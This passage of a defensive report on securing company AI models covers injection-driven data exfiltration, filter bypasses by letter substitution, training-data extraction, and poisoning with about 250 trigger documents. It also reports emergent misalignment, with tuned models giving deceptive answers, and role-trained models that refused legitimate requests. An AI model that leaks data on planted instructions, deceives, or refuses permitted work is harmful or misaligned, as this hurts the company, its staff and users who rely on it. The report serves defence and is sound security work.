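A company can also give the assistant a list of permitted destinations and have the software refuse all others, whatever the data looks like. Rahman and Kim compared this check with a filter that searched outgoing data for the secret and several encoded forms of it. The filter caught the encodings its designers had expected, but a simple substitution of letters got past it in all 20 trials. The list would have stopped every attack, including those that sent the secret to a web address resembling the trusted one, because the software compares exact names. Attacks using such an address succeeded against GPT-4o in 70% of trials.

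The list also blocks useful sites that nobody has added to it, and it fails if a permitted site passes requests on to an attacker, as happened in EchoLeak. If it covers every component that can make a request, it would stop Bob from receiving the revenue figure at his own server, but not the meeting-date attack, because Alice wants the reply to go to Bob.

### Admitting only documents that every recipient may read

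The rule that Bhatt and colleagues propose applies before the model writes anything. The software finds out who will receive the answer and admits a document to the context window only if all of those people may open it. If $P$ is the set of participants, including Alice, and $\text{ACL}(d)$ is the set of people who may open document $d$, the condition is

$$P \subseteq \text{ACL}(d)$$

When Alice replies to Bob, this rule keeps the revenue message out of the context window, so the model can't disclose the figure in any form. If Bob copied Charlie in and the reply will go to both, Charlie must also be allowed to open every document in the context window. When the model writes in a shared document, the same applies to everyone who can read that document.

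The access rule and a label policy can use the same permissions, but a label policy that blocks the finished reply leaves Alice with nothing to send. The access rule leaves out the revenue message, so the assistant can still write a reply from the rest.

However, Bob is an outsider and can open almost nothing, so a strict system would answer him using only what he had already sent or received. The company could mark some information, such as published prices, as fit for outsiders, but someone has to do this and keep the markings up to date. The approach also depends on permission clean-up, because the access lists have to be right. If Alice adds another recipient after the assistant has written the draft, the software has to check the permissions again.

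The rule also doesn't cover recipients the software can't identify. Suppose Alice asks a private question about revenue, and the search also retrieves an email from Bob. Alice is the only recipient the software identifies, so it admits both the revenue data and the email. If Bob's email makes the assistant put the revenue figure into an image address, the rule won't prevent the leak, so the company still needs to block outbound requests.

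### What suppliers had deployed by late 2026

The large suppliers relied mainly on layered defences. Microsoft combined its classifier, link removal and list of image sources with approval prompts for many actions. OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models to resist planted instructions, and Anthropic added safeguards around its models. Google sold Model Armor, one of the classifiers that Nasr and colleagues bypassed in 2025.

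Some of these layers, such as the list of image sources, enforced limits, but only on particular routes, and the ReLeak attacks got around them.

There is less evidence that suppliers have adopted the stricter designs. Microsoft uses the access rule from Bhatt and colleagues in Copilot Tuning, but only to determine who may use a fine-tuned model, not which documents an email assistant retrieves. Suppliers don't publish every detail of their safeguards, so some may have done more than customers can see.

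### Whether filters are enough

People who favour layered filters can point to how rarely attacks now succeed against the best models, and to the lack of public evidence that criminals have stolen company data from Copilot in this way. A loss of 13.4 percentage points means an assistant fails about one more task in every seven, and the company would have to accept those failures every day to prevent a theft that might never happen.

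Willison disagrees, arguing that in application security "99% is a failing grade" because attackers look for the 1% that works. Bhatt and colleagues likewise accept only access rules that software enforces every time. The adaptive tests support their position, since several defences with reported failure rates near zero failed more than 90% of the time once attackers adapted to them. A company therefore can't safely assume that a low measured failure rate will last.

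Each position is reasonable for some assistants. Filters are probably enough for an assistant that summarises public reports, because an attacker would gain little by succeeding. They are not enough for Alice's assistant if it reads outsiders' email, searches acquisition files and sends messages on its own. One successful attack on it could do far more harm than many failed tasks, so the company should rely on enforced limits and use filters to reduce the number of attacks that reach those limits.

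The company can set those limits without adopting all of CaMeL. It could keep acquisition files out of the assistant's index or stop the assistant from messaging people outside the company. An employee who needs more access could use a separate assistant that reads confidential files but no outside email. A company that buys its assistant can't rewrite the supplier's safeguards, but it can usually choose which files and connectors to make available.

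## What changes when company data is trained into the model

Alice's company could also fine-tune a model on a fixed set of documents and let employees question that model, rather than give the assistant access to live files. The argument against fine-tuning relies on three claims about an untuned model: it can't recite company text that its weights don't contain, software can check permissions at every request, and the company can revoke access or delete a document at any time. These claims are mostly right, but they leave out the risks of connecting a model to a live mailbox.

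### What a tuned model can recite

The claim about recitation is true almost by definition, except that an untuned model can still recite text from its maker's training data, which may include company documents that had already leaked onto the web. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on new data can bring out text a model memorised earlier. It shows pieces of New York Times articles that a researcher extracted from ChatGPT this way. If a company tunes the same model twice, the second round might therefore expose text from the first.

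How much of a text a tuned model recites depends heavily on how many times it was trained on that text. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) tested this with 14,500 ordinary Enron emails and 2,000 more that each contained a phone number. The researchers tuned two small models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a low-compute method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. They gave each model the text leading up to a phone number and checked whether it continued with the right digits.

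| Model | One copy in the training set | Two copies | Three copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 94.4% |

The rates for a single copy are alarming but may be overestimates. The Enron emails have been public for two decades, so the models may already have been trained on some of them. People also repeat their phone numbers across emails, so a number may appear several times even if each email appears only once.

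Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, had more control over repetition. They planted email addresses and phone numbers among 75,000 ordinary training examples, including each one between one and 50 times. In one check, they trained Gemma 2 2B repeatedly with the same 50 values, varying the number of copies. The model output none of the values when the training set contained one copy of each, 36% with five copies, and 90% with ten.

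Other models leaked very different amounts. Llama 3.2 1B leaked 64.4% of the values with ten copies, while Gemma 3 1B leaked almost none with ten copies but 61.7% with 50. A company therefore can't assume that a number of copies that is safe for one model is safe for another.

Removing duplicate files is of limited help because the same secret can appear in files that aren't copies of each other. A takeover price, for example, can appear in ten different presentations. The secrets that people discuss most are therefore probably the most exposed.

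*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models leak personal details that appear in their training inputs but aren't needed in their outputs. The models were tuned on private German hospital records to write follow-up plans, which didn't require any names. Given the text before a person's name and the name's first letter, Llama 3.2 1B completed the name correctly 25 times before tuning and 91 times afterwards, although these covered 15 different names both times. Correct completions by the larger Llama 3.1 8B fell from 83 to 48.

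The untuned models had never seen these records, so their correct answers were probably guesses at common names. A company that tests its own tuned model should run the same test on the untuned one, or it will count lucky guesses as leaks. Szep and colleagues also found that a name's frequency explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it. Noor and colleagues got a different result, probably because they trained their model to produce the planted value.

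Extraction tests also miss some leaks. Bhatt and colleagues point out that a model can disclose a confidential policy without reproducing a sentence of it. If a model has learned from hundreds of personnel decisions that the company is closing its Leeds office, a search for copied text won't detect that leak.

### Why studies of LoRA disagree

LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, to a frozen matrix of original weights, $W_0$:

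$$W = W_0 + \alpha BA$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the add-on, and the *rank* is the width of the thin matrices $A$ and $B$. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ together contain 131,072, which is less than 1% as many. This small size does not by itself mean that the add-on can't memorise much.

*Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (Wang and Li, 2025) seems to support this. Wang and Li tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers, had each model generate 1,000 texts, and ran a plagiarism detector on them. When the training data included 20 copies of each paper, more than half of the texts from fully fine-tuned models contained paraphrased copying. With LoRA, copying of every kind stayed near zero. They also tuned Llama 3.1 8B on medical conversations, and fewer than five of its generated texts closely resembled a training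 example.

Segal, Elovici and Shabtai found the opposite in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026). They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 2 7B on invented names, each paired with a ten-digit identity number. When they prompted the model with a name, they recovered an average of 9.79 of the ten digits.

| | Wang and Li | Noor and colleagues | Segal and colleagues |
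|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA rank | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| Passes through the training set | 10 | 3 | 20 |
| Most copies of one text | 20 | 50 | 1 |
| What the attacker typed | Only a marker that opens a text | The words before the secret | The person's name |
| What counted as a leak | Text resembling a training document | The email address or phone number | Correct digits |

The attacker's prompt probably explains most of the disagreement. Wang and Li's attacker gave the model no clue about which document to recall, while the other attackers supplied the start of the record they wanted. In Wang and Li's most repetitive test, the model processed each paper 200 times (20 copies in each of ten passes) and leaked almost nothing. In Noor and colleagues' test, Llama 3.2 1B processed some values only 60 times at the same rank and leaked 94.7% of them, so neither rank nor repetition can account for the difference.

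The kind of text also affects whether an add-on has room to store it. A ten-digit number contains about 33 bits of information, so 3,000 of them need roughly 12 kilobytes. Even a small add-on has ample room for that, though it might not have room for thousands of scientific papers.

Segal and colleagues also chose settings that encourage memorisation, because they needed a leaky model to test a defence on. When they joined several records into one long training text, LoRA memorised so little that they couldn't run the test properly, so they kept the records separate. Their result shows that LoRA can leak almost everything, but a typical company's model might not.

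There is some evidence that rank also matters. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, found that higher ranks increased memorisation, though each increase had a smaller effect than the last. In Szep and colleagues' test, raising the rank eightfold left the total number of leaked names unchanged but increased the number of distinct names.

Wang and Li acknowledge that stronger attacks might recover more. An employee attacking their own company's model would usually know more than Wang and Li did at the start, such as colleagues' names and what a salary letter looks like. LoRA is still a sensible choice because it is cheap, but a company shouldn't count it as a privacy safeguard.

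### Training that leaks less

The simplest precaution is to stop training early. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that after a model stops improving on documents it hasn't seen, memorisation keeps growing until training has run roughly ten times as long. Memorisation was also greater with small training sets and high learning rates (larger adjustments at each step). Stopping when the model performed best on unseen documents prevented much of the memorisation, but it helped least with rare details inside otherwise predictable text, such as a salary in a standard letter.

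Their own method compares two models. They split the records at random into halves, train a reference model on one half, and then train the model they intend to use on the other. For each token $x_t$ they calculate

$$\text{TRA}_t = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before the token. Both models learn how salary letters usually read, so ordinary wording scores near zero. Only one of them has seen Alice's salary, so those digits score high. The training then penalises any token whose score exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. If every token in a secret of length $L$ stays below the threshold, the model is at most $e^{L\epsilon}$ times as likely as the reference to produce the secret. With ten tokens and a threshold of 0.1, that is about 2.7 times.

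In tests on student essays, clinical cases and invented job applications, splitting the records in half, training a model on each half and comparing the two brought memorisation close to that of a model that had never seen the records, with little loss of quality. Nobody had to mark which details were sensitive. However, if Alice's salary appears in a letter in one half and a spreadsheet in the other, both models learn it and the comparison won't reveal it. Companies often repeat facts across documents, so they would have to group related records before splitting the data.

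Segal and colleagues' defence also uses two halves, but it is applied when the model answers. At each token, it compares two tuned models, limits any high probability that only one of them assigns, and moves most of the remaining probabilities back towards those of the untuned model. In the LoRA test, this cut the average number of correct digits from 9.79 to 0.39. The defence needs the same separation of related records and has to run three models for every answer.

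*Differential privacy* offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on guessing the attack. During training, the software limits how much each example can change the weights and adds random noise to every update. For any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example, and any set $S$ of possible resulting models, the training method $M$ satisfies

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S) + \delta$$

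A small $\varepsilon$ means that one example can barely affect the outcome, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Noor and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 5$ and recovered none of their planted values in 9,600 attempts across four models. The accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another shows the cost:

| Model | Ordinary tuning | With differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
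| Gemma 2 2B | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 54.1% | 32.4% |

The test has three possible answers, so VaultGemma ended up no better than guessing. Larger models might lose less, but Noor and colleagues tested only models with about one to two billion parameters.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than the measured result. At $\varepsilon = 5$, one example can still make an outcome about 148 times as likely. The guarantee also covers only one example at a time. For a secret that appears in 50 examples, the effective $\varepsilon$ is 250, which is practically no guarantee. Bhatt and colleagues raise this objection to using differential privacy for company data, where a secret project may fill hundreds of related files. Protecting the whole group would take so much noise that the model would learn little of use. Their objection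 is sound if the aim is to replace access control. Differential privacy could still make sense for customer records, where each person's details appear only a few times.

### Who may use a tuned model

Even careful training leaves some chance of a leak, so Bhatt and colleagues propose that a company let someone use a tuned model only if that person may open every document in its training set. If $D$ is the training set, the permitted users are the people on every document's access list:

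$$U = \bigcap_{d \in D} \text{ACL}(d)$$

The model can then recite anything it has memorised without telling a user something they weren't allowed to read.

Suppose that Alice may read four documents. Her colleague Ben may read three of them, and Carla may read one of those three.

| Training set | Permitted users | Documents × users |
|---|---|---|
| All four documents | Alice | 4 |
| The three that Ben may read | Alice and Ben | 6 |
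| The one that Carla may read | Alice, Ben and Carla | 3 |

The company's options range from a well-informed model for one person to a poorly informed model for everyone. One way to compare them is to multiply the number of documents by the number of users, which favours the middle option. But this treats every document as equally useful. If Alice needs the fourth document, which the middle option leaves out, that option is of little use to her.

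The conflict gets worse as the training set grows. If each employee had a 99% chance of being allowed to open any given document, and these chances were independent, only about one employee in 23,000 could open all the documents in a set of 1,000. Real permissions aren't independent, because departments share whole folders, so a model for the finance team is feasible even though a model for the entire company isn't.

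Microsoft's Copilot Tuning uses this rule, and Bhatt and colleagues describe two ways to apply it. If an administrator names the intended users, the software keeps only the documents that all of them may open. Otherwise, it has to find a good combination of documents and users. No known method always finds the largest combination quickly, so the product builds on a shortcut. The software takes each distinct access list as a possible group of users, collects every document that the whole group may open, and adds anyone else who may open all of those documents. It then picks the combination for which the number of users times the number of documents is highest.

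The example has only three distinct lists, and the shortcut finds the best answer. The shortcut can miss the best group when no single document's list matches it, but Bhatt and colleagues argue that in many companies a few lists cover most documents.

The rule depends on the access lists being right. If human resources has shared the salary spreadsheet with everyone by mistake, the software will allow it into the training data for a model that everyone may use. Retrieval can expose the spreadsheet too, so an untuned model is not necessarily safe. But with retrieval the company only has to correct the list, while with a tuned model it also has to withdraw the model or train it again.

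Teaching the model who may know what is, like putting access rules in a prompt, too unreliable to protect secrets, so a company can't use it to avoid the rule. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues trained six models to answer or refuse according to the user's role in an invented organisation. In one of their two datasets, the models answered between 24% and 34% of the requests they should have refused, and refused about a fifth of legitimate ones.

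Almheiri and colleagues also describe AdapterSwap, an earlier system that trains a separate LoRA add-on for each level of access. Software chooses the add-ons when a request arrives, so a user with low clearance never uses weights trained on restricted text. This restores the access check at each request, but for groups of documents instead of individual ones. Someone also has to train and maintain the add-ons.

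### Revoking access and deleting documents

Suppose that Ben changes jobs and loses access to one of his three documents. A connected assistant stops retrieving it for him. But if he uses a model trained on all three, the company must either take the whole model away from him, including what it learned from the two documents he may still read, or train a new one. It must also regularly check the model's users against the access lists, because permissions can change after training.

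Deleting a document is harder still. As with a poisoned training example, the reliable method is to train again without it.

LoRA makes part of this easier. Because the original weights never changed, removing the add-on restores the untuned model exactly. A company that keeps one add-on per department can delete everything learned from finance data without affecting the other departments' add-ons. To remove a single finance document, it has to retrain only the finance add-on, which takes far less computation than retraining the whole model.

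*Machine unlearning* is meant to stop a tuned model from producing particular text without retraining it from scratch. One method, UnDial, lowers the probability the model assigns to the tokens in a secret, then trains the model on these altered predictions. Szep and colleagues found that UnDial and preference training, which rewards a model for leaving out personal details, generally balanced privacy and quality more consistently than differential privacy. Differential privacy did better in some tests, reducing one measure of leaked names by more than 60%, but its results varied between runs.

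Those results are weak evidence that a company can delete a chosen document. The researchers applied UnDial to one set of names and then tried to extract different ones, so they measured whether the model became less likely to reveal names in general. A lower extraction rate also doesn't prove that the information is gone. If a customer has a legal right to deletion, retraining the model without their data is much easier to defend than a test in which the model happened not to mention them.

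The copies that retrieval leaves in chat histories and logs are easier to deal with than data trained into the model, because they are ordinary records that a company or its supplier can find and erase.

### Changes in the model's behaviour

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, even when the training data is harmless. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo before and after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully rose from around 5% to more than 30%.

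That model is long obsolete, but later work suggested why refusals are fragile. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model that begins with an apology will usually go on to refuse, but ordinary tuning can easily change how answers begin. When the researchers limited how much tuning could change those opening tokens, the models kept more of their refusals. A customer who tunes through a supplier may be unable to apply this method, but can repeat the supplier's safety tests after tuning.

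Weakened refusals matter less for a finance team than for a public chatbot, since Alice has no interest in asking for dangerous instructions. But a broader change in behaviour would affect her. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws and didn't mention them. The tuned model wrote insecure code, but it also gave malicious or deceptive answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a class, so the flawed code alone didn't cause it.

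Later in 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect by training models on bad medical, financial and sporting advice (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*). It appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters, and even with a rank-1 LoRA adapter. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, published by OpenAI researchers the same year, found that training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore normal behaviour.

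These experiments used training sets full of bad examples. A company's code archive also contains old security flaws, but most of the code is sound, so the effect is probably much weaker there. The risk looks greater for a narrow dataset with a consistent fault, such as sales conversations in which staff routinely misled customers.

Someone can also plant bad examples deliberately. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models from scratch on data that included documents with a hidden trigger phrase followed by gibberish. About 250 such documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. This number hardly changed between a model with 600 million parameters and one with 13 billion, although the larger model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.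 In the paper's fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training set.

A company therefore can't assume that a large archive will dilute an attack. If it trains on raw email, Bob can add to the training data by emailing its employees, and 250 messages over a year might not attract attention. He has less influence if the company trains the model to predict only its employees' replies, because he can write the questions but not the answers. Making a model produce gibberish is much simpler than making it steal a file, so the 250 figure doesn't show how many documents a more useful attack would need.

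With retrieval, Bob may need to plant only one document, as long as the software finds it for the right question. Poisoning the weights takes more effort and patience, but it can affect every user of the model.

### Whether tuning weakens resistance to injection

Models also learn through training to prioritize their user's instructions over those in a retrieved document. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so it could presumably weaken this tendency too. The refusal experiments don't show whether it does, because their harmful requests came from the user.

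The company's examples might teach the model to do what incoming emails ask, which is close to what Bob needs. Suppose the company trains a model on thousands of emails and the replies its staff sent. In most of them, a customer asks for something and an employee provides it. Few examples would show employees ignoring suspicious requests, since people who spot a fraudulent email usually delete it instead of replying.

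Tuning can also make a model more resistant to planted instructions. A company could include examples of such instructions and the correct responses in its training data, as some model makers do. A model that tuning has narrowed to one task, such as sorting invoices into categories, may also be less able to carry out an attacker's instructions. To find out how tuning has affected resistance, a company should run the same injection tests before and after it, even if the supplier's untuned model has excellent published results, because those results are for different weights.

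A model's resistance to prompt injection matters little if nobody can deliver an injection. For example, the company might tune a model on its published contracts so that its lawyers can draft clauses in the house style. The lawyers type their own requests, the model has no tools or connectors, and the page shows plain text. Bob can't get an email into the context window, so he would have had to poison the training set to influence the model. Even then, he would receive no data, because the model can't send messages and the page doesn't load images.

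This model is safer from Bob than an untuned assistant that reads Alice's mailbox and can send messages. It also holds less data to steal, because it contains only what was in its training set when training began, while retrieval can reach this morning's acquisition plan and every file Alice may open. A company that follows the advice to leave a model untuned can therefore end up with the riskier system if it then connects that model to everything.

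However, most of the advantage comes from having no connections. The company could give an untuned model a small store of the same contracts, allow only its lawyers to add documents, and show the answers as plain text. Bob would again have no way to plant text or get data out. The company could also remove a contract from the store in seconds.

### Systems that combine tuning and retrieval

Combining fine-tuning with retrieval can ease the trade-off between training a model on little data and restricting it to few users. In the example with Alice, Ben and Carla, the company could tune a model only on the document that all three may read, and retrieve each of the others only for people allowed to read it. They could then all use the same model, with answers drawing on all four documents for Alice, three for Ben and one for Carla. This works well if the company uses tuning for style and vocabulary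 and retrieval for confidential facts.

The access rule then has to cover both sources. If $D$ is the training set, $C$ is the set of documents in the context window, and $P$ is everyone who will receive the answer, Bhatt and colleagues' principle requires

$$P \subseteq \bigcap_{d \in D \cup C} \text{ACL}(d)$$

A model can reveal confidential data from its training set even when the retrieval filter works correctly. Suppose Alice answers Bob's email using a model tuned on confidential finance reports. The filter leaves out every document that Bob isn't allowed to open, but the model may have memorised a revenue figure from the reports. If Bob's email contains the opening words of the sentence in which the figure appeared, the model could include the figure in Alice's reply. Under a strict reading of the rule, Alice needs a separate model for email to outsiders, trained only on data they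 are allowed to read.

Output filters are a poor substitute because, as Bhatt and colleagues note, data loss prevention tools can look for patterns such as account numbers but can't tell whether an answer came from a training document that the recipient isn't allowed to open. To be safe, software that uses information-flow labels would have to attach the restrictions of every training document to everything the model writes. If the model were tuned on finance reports, this would block every message to anyone outside finance, including one that only confirms the time of a meeting.

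Restricted data can also enter the weights when a company retrains the model on the assistant's own conversations. The company may want to use good past answers as training examples, and many of these will quote retrieved passages. If Alice once asked about the fourth document, the stored answer may contain its main figures, even though the document was never in the training set. A model trained on that conversation could later repeat the figures to Ben. To prevent this, the software has to record which documents were used in each answer and give the conversation the combined restrictions of all of them. A company that didn't keep those records can't reliably work out the restrictions later, so it is safer to leave the old conversations out of the training set.
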